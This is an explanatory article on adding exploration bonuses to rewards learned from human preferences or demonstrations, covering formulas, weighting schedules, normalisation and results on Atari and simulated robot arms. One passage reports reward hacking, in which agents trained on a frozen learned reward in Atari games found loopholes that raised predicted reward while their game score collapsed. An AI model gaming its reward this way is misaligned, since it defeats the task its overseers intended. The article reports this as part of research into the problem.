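# Combining exploration bonuses with rewards learned from people in reinforcement learning

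## What are exploration bonuses and learned rewards, and why combine them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each step, and in textbook problems somebody has written the rule for it in advance. Nobody has such a rule for many tasks, such as summarising a book well or cleaning a table properly, so researchers train a second model on people's judgements, or on recordings of people doing the task, to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. This prediction is called a learned reward. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the program generates for itself when it reaches something new to it, whatever people think of the new thing. The bonus is meant to make the program try behaviour it would otherwise never try. The combined reward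 is the learned reward plus a weighted exploration bonus.

### Agents, policies and returns

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) defines the standard terms. The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

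Take a simulated robot arm in front of a closed drawer. The state lists the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the drawer. An action drives the motors for a fraction of a second. The reward is 1 at the step when the drawer opens and 0 at every other step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a policy that opens the drawer on the tenth step has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and one that takes thirty steps has about 0.75. Training therefore favours the quicker policy.

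Every policy that never opens the drawer has a return of 0. An arm that brushes the handle scores the same as one that never comes near it, so the training algorithm gets no signal for improving the policy. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Exploration bonuses are intrinsic rewards. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from psychology, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to Harlow's 1950 observation that monkeys would work at puzzles with no outside inducement. In that paper, an extrinsic reward comes from an external source and relates directly to the task, while an intrinsic reward usually isn't tied to a particular task and encourages behaviour, such as exploring, that helps with problems in general.

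A learned reward counts as extrinsic because it stands for the task, even though a neural network computes it, possibly on the same machine as the agent. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) treat it this way in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their environment returns no reward, so they use the average prediction of several reward models as the extrinsic reward and add the exploration bonus to it.

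### Five exploration bonuses

The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in a state n times, it receives

1/√n

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The square root has a statistical reason. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, who credit this form of bonus to Strehl and Littman (2008), point out that the agent's uncertainty about an action's consequences shrinks at that same rate. They also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus which falls as fast as 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because it explores too little.

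Counting visits stops being useful when states rarely repeat, as with video game screens. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count. They fit a model that assigns a probability to each screen, then measure how much that probability rises after the model is trained on the screen once more. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A screen whose probability rises from 2% to 3% has a pseudo-count of about 2. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 20, because one more sighting barely changed the model.

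Another family of bonuses pays for failed predictions. In Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, the bonus comes from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which contains a forward model: a network that takes the current state and action and predicts the next state. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction,

(η/2) · ‖φ̂(next state) − φ(next state)‖²

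where φ(next state) is a compressed description of what actually happened, φ̂ is the forward model's prediction of it, and η is a scaling factor. The bonus shrinks as the forward model trains on similar transitions and its predictions improve. The compression matters because raw images contain much that the agent has no part in. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which a pixel-by-pixel predictor would go on getting wrong indefinitely. They therefore train φ on a different job, working out which action the agent took from the states before and after it, so that φ has no reason to encode the leaves.

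Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave up predicting the future altogether. They fill a neural network f with random weights and freeze it, so that it turns each observation x into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list, and the bonus is its error:

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

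Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as similar ones accumulate. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, training f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples grew. A good enough training method might find a copy of f that is right everywhere, which would remove the bonus even for new observations, but ordinary training did not do so in this experiment.

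Disagreement can serve as the measure of novelty too. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train an ensemble of five forward models, each from different starting weights and on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

average over the models of ‖fᵢ(state, action) − f̄(state, action)‖²

with f̄ for the mean prediction. Where the agent has plenty of data the models agree and the bonus is small. They come to agree even about random events, since each model settles on the average outcome, and this protects the agent from the pull of pure noise.

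The last of the five measures distance. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, pass every state through a fixed random network to get a short list of numbers y, store all these lists, and pay

log(‖y − yₖ‖ + 1)

where yₖ is the k-th nearest list in the store (they use k = 3). A large distance marks a rarely visited region, because states there have few close neighbours, a relation that *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates for the fourth-nearest neighbour. As similar states pile up the distance goes to 0 and the bonus to log 1, which is also 0. The name "state entropy" refers to the quantity that the agent ends up increasing, a statistical measure of how widely and evenly it spreads its visits.

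All five formulas are state-novelty bonuses, and none includes any information about the task. They give equally unfamiliar states the same bonus, whether people would like or dislike them. The bonuses also tend to fade with experience. Yuan considers this a defect because an agent stops exploring once its bonus runs out. But when the bonus is added to a task reward, fading is more of an advantage because it leaves the agent with the task reward alone.

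### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is the usual example of sparse reward. The player crosses rooms full of traps, and even with the best play, points come hundreds of steps apart. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent that presses buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

In 2016 the pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In October 2018 Burda and colleagues reported a mean score of 8,152 for an agent with the random network distillation bonus. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without the bonus, and the average human player scores 4,753. Their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. An agent that received only the bonus, without seeing the game's score, still found more than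 half of the rooms.

Results on the other games in the same experiment were mixed. On *Solaris* the agent with the bonus scored 3,282 and the one without it 3,387, and on *Pitfall!* neither found any positive reward. An agent with a forward-prediction bonus in the same set-up scored only 400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, well below the agent with no bonus, because it got stuck on events it could not predict. Even the agent that succeeded on that game rarely finished the level, which requires the player to save keys for two doors at the end instead of using them on easier doors that bring points at once. These results date from 2018, and *BYOL-Explore* (2022), whose agent also earns its bonus from prediction errors, reports better results than both random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest.

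Pathak and colleagues had found a starker contrast with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in a maze from the game *Doom*, where the only reward was at a goal 270 steps from the start. Without the bonus, the agent never learned to reach the goal, and with it the score was 100%. When they moved the start back to 350 steps, two thirds of the runs with the bonus succeeded. They ran each method only three times, so the exact fractions are imprecise, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

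In all of these experiments, the extrinsic reward was correct by definition because it was the game's own score or a fixed goal. The results are therefore evidence about finding a reward that already exists.

### Learning a reward from preference labels

A preference label records which of two pieces of behaviour a person judged better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent and asked which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward model fitted to their answers supplied the reward for the rest.

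To get from comparisons to numbers the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A, and R_B the same for clip B. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the predicted totals for A and B are 2.0 and 1.0, the probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave more probable. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, which is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to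 71% and keeps a few careless answers from distorting the fit.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102.0 and 101.0 also give 73%, so the labels don't determine the zero point of the learned reward. The researchers have to rescale the reward before they use it, which complicates weighing it against a bonus. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the common way to connect preferences with rewards.

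### Learning a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person or an expert agent doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. Yu and colleagues stress that the problem has no unique answer, since many rewards fit the same recordings. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

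One common remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the expert produces a course of action with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward for that course of action. This extends the Bradley-Terry assumption from two candidates to every possible course of action. The fitted reward is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Computing these probabilities requires a sum over every possible course of action, which researchers can only approximate in large problems.

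Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids the sum by training a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives the reward in the form

−ln(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's probability that a given state and action came from the expert. Behaviour that the discriminator rates at 10% earns 0.11, at 50% it earns 0.69 and at 90% it earns 2.30. (Some papers label the two classes the other way round, and the reward then reads −ln D.) The agent acts, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour alongside the demonstrations, the agent trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

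A GAIL reward is a learned reward that measures how closely the agent's behavior resembles the expert's at the current stage of training, and it changes whenever the agent does. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that it may not correspond to any true reward for the task, though it can lead the agent to visit the same states and take the same actions as often as the expert does.

### Language models

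Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models with a reward learned from people's preferences. Yu and colleagues credit InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, with establishing RLHF as a way to fit such models to human intent. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action adds the next word or part of a word, and people compare whole answers instead of video clips. Training starts from a language model that already writes fluently, and developers keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model. They subtract a KL penalty from the learned reward (KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, who defined the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions). For a single answer, the penalty is a constant times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If training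 has made an answer four times as likely, the penalty is 1.39 times the constant. Developers use the penalty because the reward model was trained mostly on answers like those of the reference model, and its scores become less trustworthy as the text moves away from them.

### The case for combining them

A reward model learns only about behaviour that has been produced and judged. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the clips come from the agent's own attempts. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the loop in four phases. First, the current policy, which is random at the start, produces behaviour. A labeller then compares pairs of segments from that behaviour, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on the resulting reward.

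A robot arm trained in that loop starts by waving about at random, people compare clips of the waving, and the reward model learns to predict which clips they prefer. If the arm never touches the drawer handle, the labellers never see it do so, and the reward model can only guess the value of a pull from data about waving. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game already awards points for the key, so the first agent to stumble on it collects them. The arm's first lucky pull may receive no reward or a negative one, and training may steer the policy away from pulling before any labeller has seen it. A bonus for unfamiliar positions of arm and drawer helps in two ways, because it rewards the pull whatever the reward model predicts and adds the recording to the clips that people may judge.

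Demonstrations leave a different gap. The discriminator has examples of good behaviour from the expert, but the agent still has to learn to produce that behaviour. While everything the agent does is easy to tell apart from what the expert does, D stays close to 0, and so does the reward, −ln(1 − D). The reward then barely differs between the agent's attempts, so the arm has the same problem it had with the sparse reward for the drawer.

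One weakness of this argument is that a learned reward need not be sparse. A person can prefer a clip in which the arm moves towards the drawer handle, long before it touches anything, and a reward model fitted to such labels gradually leads the agent to the drawer. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human feedback did better on some tasks than agents trained on the true reward, and they suggest that the human labels may have produced a reward that gave the agent more guidance. An exploration bonus is probably most useful when early attempts contain no partial progress for labellers to prefer, and less useful when they can see such progress in a clip of a second or two.

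## How are the two rewards added together?

The usual method is a weighted sum. At training step t the agent receives

r_total = r_learned + β_t · r_bonus

where r_learned is the reward model's output for the current state and action, r_bonus is the exploration bonus and β_t is the bonus weight. Liang and colleagues use this formula in RUNE (short for Reward Uncertainty for Exploration), a method they tested on simulated robot arms. The learned reward is the average prediction of three reward models trained on the same preference labels, and the bonus is the standard deviation of the three predictions. Suppose the models predict 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for a pull on the drawer handle. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.16, so with a weight of 0.05 the arm receives 0.408.

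Training maximises the discounted sum of r_total. Researchers then judge the finished agent on the task reward alone, as Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up*. Some papers write r_total differently, but the same choices arise in every version. Yu and colleagues, for example, describe one with a balancing coefficient between 0 and 1.

### The bonus weight over time

Liang and colleagues shrink the weight exponentially:

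β_t = β_0(1 − ρ)^t

They start from β_0 = 0.05 and try three decay rates ρ, which behave very differently:

| Decay rate ρ | Steps until the weight halves | Weight after 10,000 steps | Weight after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 690 | 0.000002 | practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,900 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

After 10,000 steps, the slowest schedule weights the bonus about 20,000 times as heavily as the fastest. Liang and colleagues were able to tune such settings and report the best results because their simulator measures success. People who need a learned reward often have no such measure and would have to choose ρ by watching the agent.

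The schedule shrinks the bonus further as it fades on its own. With a count bonus and ρ = 0.0001, a hundredth visit to a state at step 10,000 adds 0.0018 to the reward, against 0.05 for a first visit at the start. The schedule depends on the step number, regardless of what the agent has found, so an arm that first touches the drawer at step 60,000 gets a bonus of about 0.0001.

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a software library and comparison of eight exploration bonuses, uses the same exponential formula. *ICPO* (2025), a training method for language models, instead starts the weight below its maximum. Its intrinsic reward comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers, and the weight on that reward rises until 40% of the way through training, then falls linearly. The paper's reason for this schedule is that low-probability answers are hard to assess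 early on, when the model still spreads its probability widely, and any that remain late in training may be mostly noise.

### What a unit of learned reward is worth

Preference labels don't fix the zero point or scale of a learned reward, so both can change even when people's preferences don't. A weight on the exploration bonus that works now may therefore stop working later, which isn't a problem with a game score because its units are fixed.

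The labels compare clips of equal length, so they don't determine the learned reward's zero point: the same constant could be added to every step's reward without changing the comparisons. If all episodes have the same length, this constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and doesn't affect the trade-off with the bonus. If episodes can end early, a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong them, while a negative one encourages it to finish them. The constant can also affect exploration. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, note that shifting rewards below zero makes an agent optimistic about what it hasn't tried. A network that estimates future reward typically starts with estimates near zero, so untried actions look better than tried ones that have brought negative rewards.

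The reward model's scale is the bigger problem for β. Liang and colleagues took their labels from a scripted teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels never contradict each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preferred clip that leads by 1 incurs a penalty of 0.31. If the reward model doubles all its rewards, the lead is 2 and the penalty falls to 0.13. At ten times the original rewards, the penalty is 0.00005. Scaling up the rewards keeps improving the fit without changing any ranking, so no finite scale is best. The final scale depends on incidental things such as how long training runs.

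Suppose the learned reward is 0.1 higher for pulling the handle than for waving in some odd position, and waving earns 4 more in bonus. At β = 0.05, that bonus adds 0.2, so the arm waves. If further training on the same labels multiplies the learned reward by ten while β stays the same, the learned reward favors pulling by 1.0, which exceeds the 0.2 bonus, so the arm pulls the handle.

Labels from people contradict each other, and these contradictions do determine the scale. If 73% of labellers prefer clip A to clip B, a lead of 1 fits best, because a larger lead would worsen the fit to the other 27% of labels more than it improved the fit to the 73%. But the unit of reward then depends on how consistently people answer. If a more hurried group preferred A only 60% of the time, the best lead would be 0.41, and the same β would carry about two and a half times as much weight relative to the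 learned reward, even if both groups wanted the same thing.

### Bringing the rewards to a common scale

Liang and colleagues pass each reward model's output through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, citing the ambiguity of preference labels. This limits the stretching but doesn't fix the scale, since a lead can still grow from 0.1 to 1.0. It also limits RUNE's bonus, because three numbers between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of roughly 1 at most. With a weight of 0.05, the bonus can add only about 0.05 per step. Liang and colleagues also used 0.05 as the starting weight for the prediction-error and distance bonuses they compared with RUNE, although those bonuses have no such ceiling.

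The common remedy for the bonus is to divide it by a running estimate of its standard deviation. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the method RUNE builds on, does this with a state-novelty bonus. Burda and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation of the bonus's discounted sums, because prediction errors vary greatly in size between games and during training. They then give the game score a coefficient of 2 and the bonus a coefficient of 1.

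Whitening also subtracts the running mean. *DEIR* (2023) whitens the bonus with moving averages that keep 90% of their old value at each update. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gives an example of why the mean matters when comparing bonuses. One method gives every step a bonus of 200, while another gives 1 to new states and 0 to the rest. The 200s are larger but don't favour any state, and subtracting the mean reduces them all to zero. *Beyond Surprise* whitens only for such comparisons and trains on the bonus divided by its standard deviation. Training on a whitened bonus brings back the zero-point problem, because subtracting the mean makes the bonus negative in ordinary states and an agent may gain by ending an episode early.

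Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained agents on *Super Mario Bros.* with no task reward and on a grid-world puzzle with a key and a door, ten runs each. With almost every bonus the agents failed to explore unless the bonus was normalised in some way. Dividing by a running standard deviation is the usual default, but rescaling to a fixed range between the minimum and the maximum worked more reliably on *Super Mario Bros.*

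Normalisation can stop the bonus from fading as the agent gets to know its surroundings. This happens if the divisor follows recent bonuses closely, because it then shrinks as they shrink. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, standardise the bonus within each batch of experience and report that, with a fixed weight, it stayed at about the same level throughout training. A schedule for β then has to reduce the bonus over time.

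Two rewards of similar size can add up to very different totals if one arrives more often. In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019), the agent receives a bonus at every step but a task reward of 1 only on success. If the normalised bonus averages 0.5 and its discount factor is 0.99, its discounted sum is about 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50, which makes a single reward of 1 negligible. The paper therefore multiplies the task reward by three times the estimated sum, here 150. A learned reward usually arrives at every step too, so the mismatch is smaller than with a sparse reward.

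### Rewards that change during training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. The combined reward can change, because the bonus changes as the agent gains experience and the learned reward changes whenever new labels come in. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues point out that the bonus also depends on the agent's history, which the current state may not show, so the agent can get different bonuses for identical screens. They therefore give their agent the previous bonus as an input, along with a memory of the episode so far.

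Stored experience makes the problem worse. On-policy methods discard experience after learning from it, so old rewards don't accumulate. Early work on preference labels used these methods for this reason, although they need much more experience. Off-policy methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Each stored step keeps the reward that the reward model gave it at the time, so after a few rounds of labelling the buffer holds rewards from several reward models. For example, an early pull on the drawer may still carry a negative reward from a model trained without any examples of drawer pulls.

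Lee and colleagues solve this by relabelling, which means recomputing the learned reward of every step in the buffer after each update of the reward model. On a simulated four-legged walker with 1,400 preference labels, relabelling clearly improved performance over ten runs. Performance improved further when the agent had a phase of pure exploration before the first labels. That phase is also a way of combining the rewards, because the agent trains on the bonus alone at first and on the learned reward alone afterwards.

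In RUNE, both the reward and the bonus have to be relabelled after each round of labels, because the bonus is the disagreement between the reward models. Liang and colleagues store the models' new average and standard deviation for every step, and both stay correct until the next round. They apply β_t only when they draw a step from the buffer, so that old steps get the current weight. State-novelty bonuses go out of date even between rounds. For example, a count bonus stored as 1 on the first visit to a state should be 0.1 after a hundred visits. For the distance bonus in their comparison, Liang and colleagues measure each state against a random sample of 512 states from the buffer, because comparing it with the whole buffer would take longer as the buffer grows.

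### Separate value estimates

Many agents contain a value network, which estimates the return still to come from a given state. Because a return is a sum, it splits into two parts:

V = V_task + V_bonus

Burda and colleagues train one output of the network on each reward and add the outputs. This lets them use different discount factors, 0.999 for the game score and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the factor for the bonus as well made it worse.

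The split also lets the two returns end at different times. In Burda and colleagues' agent, the return from the score stops at "game over", while the return from the bonus continues into the next game. If losing a life cut off all future bonuses, the agent would avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room. In their view, the only real penalty for an exploring agent that fails is having to replay familiar ground. The return from the score has to stop because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Letting the bonus return continue increased the number of rooms the agents found, though their average score stayed about the same.

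It is less clear whether separate estimates help when both returns have the same discount factor and end together. Burda and colleagues expected them to help, but a single estimate did slightly better. Yuan and colleagues found that two estimates did better than one in a maze game, both with a fixed maze and with 200 layouts. With 200 layouts, however, an agent without any bonus already reached the goal half the time, and the bonuses added little. The stronger reason to use separate estimates is that the two returns can have different discount factors and end at different times.

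Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) go further in *Agent57* and use two whole networks, one for each reward. They had found that a single network could fail even in simple environments, especially when the rewards differed in both size and frequency or when one was much noisier. They show mathematically that, under a simple form of training, two networks optimise the same objective as one, but in practice each can adapt to the scale of its own reward. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, describes the same motive as keeping the training updates for the two rewards from interfering with each other. Separation should also suit learned rewards, because a new reward model then makes only one of the two sets of reward targets out of date.

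### Several policies instead of one

The agent in *Never Give Up* learns a family of policies instead of relying on a single β. Its bonus combines novelty within the current episode, measured against a memory that starts empty each time, with a slower-changing factor for novelty over the agent's lifetime. This bonus is designed never to disappear, so a policy trained on one fixed sum would never stop exploring. Badia and colleagues therefore train one network on several weights at once, from β = 0 up to a maximum, with the weight as an input. The β = 0 policy learns from the exploring policies' experience but maximizes only the score, so running the network with β = 0 switches exploration off. The discount factor falls from 0.997 for that policy to 0.99 for the most exploratory one. The agent averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!*, where Burda and colleagues' agent had found no positive reward.

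*Never Give Up* picks a member of the family at random for each episode, which wastes experience on games that need little exploration. On *Surround*, the agent did about as well as random play, although the algorithm it was built on achieved the best possible score. Agent57 instead uses a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, to select one of 32 pairs of bonus weight and discount factor before each episode. The bandit favours pairs that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. It uses only the latest 160 episodes during training, because the best pair changes as the agent learns. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set.

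The bandit ranks the pairs by the game's true score. With a learned reward, it would have to rank them by the reward model's predictions, and it could choose the amount of exploration that led to the behaviour the model overrated most. The β = 0 policy would still receive no bonus, but it would be only as good as the learned reward.

Morere and Ramos treat exploring and doing the task as two objectives. Their agent learns a value Q for the task and a value U for the bonus, and picks the action with the highest

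Q + κU

where κ plays the part of the bonus weight. In an ordinary sum, old bonuses remain baked into the value estimate, and a change of β affects only new rewards unless one retrains on all the past data. Here a change of κ takes effect at the next action. An experimenter can stop exploration once a budget runs out, or raise κ if the agent seems stuck on a mediocre solution. In their tests on control tasks and a simulated robot arm, the method did better than agents with a bonus added to the reward.

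Setting κ to 0 immediately removes the bonus from the agent's choices, but may not produce the best policy for the task. Q was learned while the agent was mixing both objectives, so it estimates the task return of an agent that keeps exploring. More training at κ = 0 corrects this. The family in *Never Give Up* avoids this problem because it trains a separate estimate for β = 0 from the start.

### Setting the weight automatically

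Nguyen and Nguyen use a small network to set the weight for each state. They train it to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task return that follows, and limit its output to between 0.1 and 2. States where novelty tends to precede success thus get a larger bonus. They tested the method on five grid-world tasks, with five runs each, against fixed weights from 0.1 to 2. On four tasks, the main gains were faster early learning and less variation between runs, rather than a higher final score. On the two door tasks where the researchers traced the weights in detail, the weights fell towards the minimum as the agent mastered the task.

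The fifth task was a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. Nearly every return was zero, so the network had no correlation to learn from and its weights stayed close to their initial values. The method therefore adapts least when rewards are rarest, which is when an agent most needs to explore. A learned reward would avoid this problem by providing a value at every step. But the network would then learn from the correlation with predicted success, so it would raise the bonus wherever the reward model's predictions were high, including where they were wrong.

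Other automatic methods make coarser adjustments. Nguyen and Nguyen describe two of them. AIRS (2023) switches between bonuses according to the task return each is expected to bring, and EIPO (2022) uses constrained optimisation to suppress the bonus once exploration is no longer needed. *SuS* (2026) also learns its weights during training, but they balance two exploration bonuses against each other, so the weight of exploration relative to the task must still be chosen separately.

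## Do bonuses help when the reward comes from preference labels?

Bonuses have usually helped on simulated robot arms, in experiments where a program supplied the labels in place of people. Many of the gains, though, depend on one or two training runs. This line of work began with experiments that used labels without a bonus.

### Labels alone, on Atari games

People can try to steer exploration through their labels, by preferring clips in which the agent is heading somewhere promising. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that contractors did this and it backfired. The experiments covered nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 labels per game on clips of about 1.7 seconds. Most labels came from a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, and the contractors labelled clips in a smaller set of runs.

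On *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents that learned from labels alone made no progress, even though a program supplied accurate labels. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so a labeller can't convey much by comparing them. On *Hero*, extra labels made no difference for the same kind of agent.

Demonstrations worked better. Agents that first imitated recordings of an expert game tester and then trained on the learned reward did learn to play the games that need a lot of exploration. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a clear improvement. On *Enduro*, where the expert played rather poorly, the recordings lowered the agent's score.

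The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues thought this might give human labels an advantage on the hard games, but the labels instead created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Human labels beat the program's labels only on *Beamrider* and did clearly worse on *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Other causes of the failure on *Montezuma's Revenge* were that the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and that the game is very sensitive to labelling errors.

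The pits may be explained by the reward model in these experiments, which takes only the screen as input and keeps no record of past visits. If labellers liked a walk towards a ladder, that walk earns as much reward the hundredth time as the first, whereas a count bonus would have fallen to a tenth of its initial value by then. Labellers also can't tell that the agent has made the same move many times before, because they watch only 1.7 seconds at a time.

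Reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the learned reward while failing at the task, appeared when labelling stopped. The researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. On *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agent found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the labellers saw clips of the loophole and could rate them lower, and any fall in the score was temporary. An exploration bonus might therefore help by leading the agent to a loophole early, provided people are still labelling.

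### Exploring before the first label

PEBBLE, the 2021 method of Lee and colleagues, deals with uninformative early clips by exploring first. Before it has a learned reward, the agent trains only on a distance bonus much like that of Seo and colleagues. This phase lasts 9,000 steps in later experiments with robot arms. Labelling begins afterwards, so the first clips show an arm that has reached in many directions and perhaps bumped into the drawer.

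The bonus stops before training on the learned reward starts, so it can't change which behaviour is best under that reward. But this means deliberate exploration stops just as the labels start to come in. If the arm didn't touch the handle in the first phase, it has to find it later through the ordinary randomness of its actions or by following the learned reward.

The exploration phase improved results on the four-legged walker mentioned earlier, but a program supplied the labels in that experiment. Lee and colleagues also ran small trials in which they gave between 50 and 200 labels themselves and taught agents new behaviours. Those trials had no comparison group without the exploration phase, so they don't show how much that phase contributed relative to the rest of the method.

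### Disagreement between reward models as the bonus

RUNE keeps giving the agent an exploration bonus after labeling starts. It builds on PEBBLE and begins with the same exploration phase. A simulated teacher then compares pairs of 50-step clips from the agent's stored experience. Three reward models train on these labels, each starting from different random weights and seeing the labels in different random batches. The agent trains on the average of their predictions plus a bonus, which is the weighted standard deviation of those predictions, until the next round of labels, when the reward models train again.

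In the earlier example, the three models predicted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for a pull on the drawer handle, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.16. Suppose the teacher then compares several clips containing pulls, and the predictions move to 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. The learned reward rises to 0.60 and the bonus drops to about 0.016. The arm went to the handle partly because the models' predictions differed, and the teacher's comparisons of the resulting clips brought those predictions closer together.

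A state-novelty bonus would also pay the arm for waving in some odd position it has never tried. RUNE pays almost nothing for this if all three models agree that waving is useless. Liang and colleagues argue that the bonus therefore directs exploration to the places where more labels would help. The argument depends on disagreement being a good guide to ignorance. Three models that share their labels can also share a mistake, and RUNE then gives no bonus for the behaviour that would expose it. (Researchers who worry more about overrated behaviour subtract the disagreement from the reward instead.)

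Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates at the end of training, as means and standard deviations over five runs. They used PrefPPO, an on-policy method, for Button Press and PEBBLE for the other tasks.

| Task | Labels | No bonus | RUNE | Fewer labels | No bonus | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
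| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
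| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE did better in twelve of the fourteen comparisons and tied in the other two, where both methods always succeeded. This consistency is the best evidence in the table. The "no bonus" agents had already been through PEBBLE's exploration phase or a similar one, so RUNE's gains are in addition to any from that phase.

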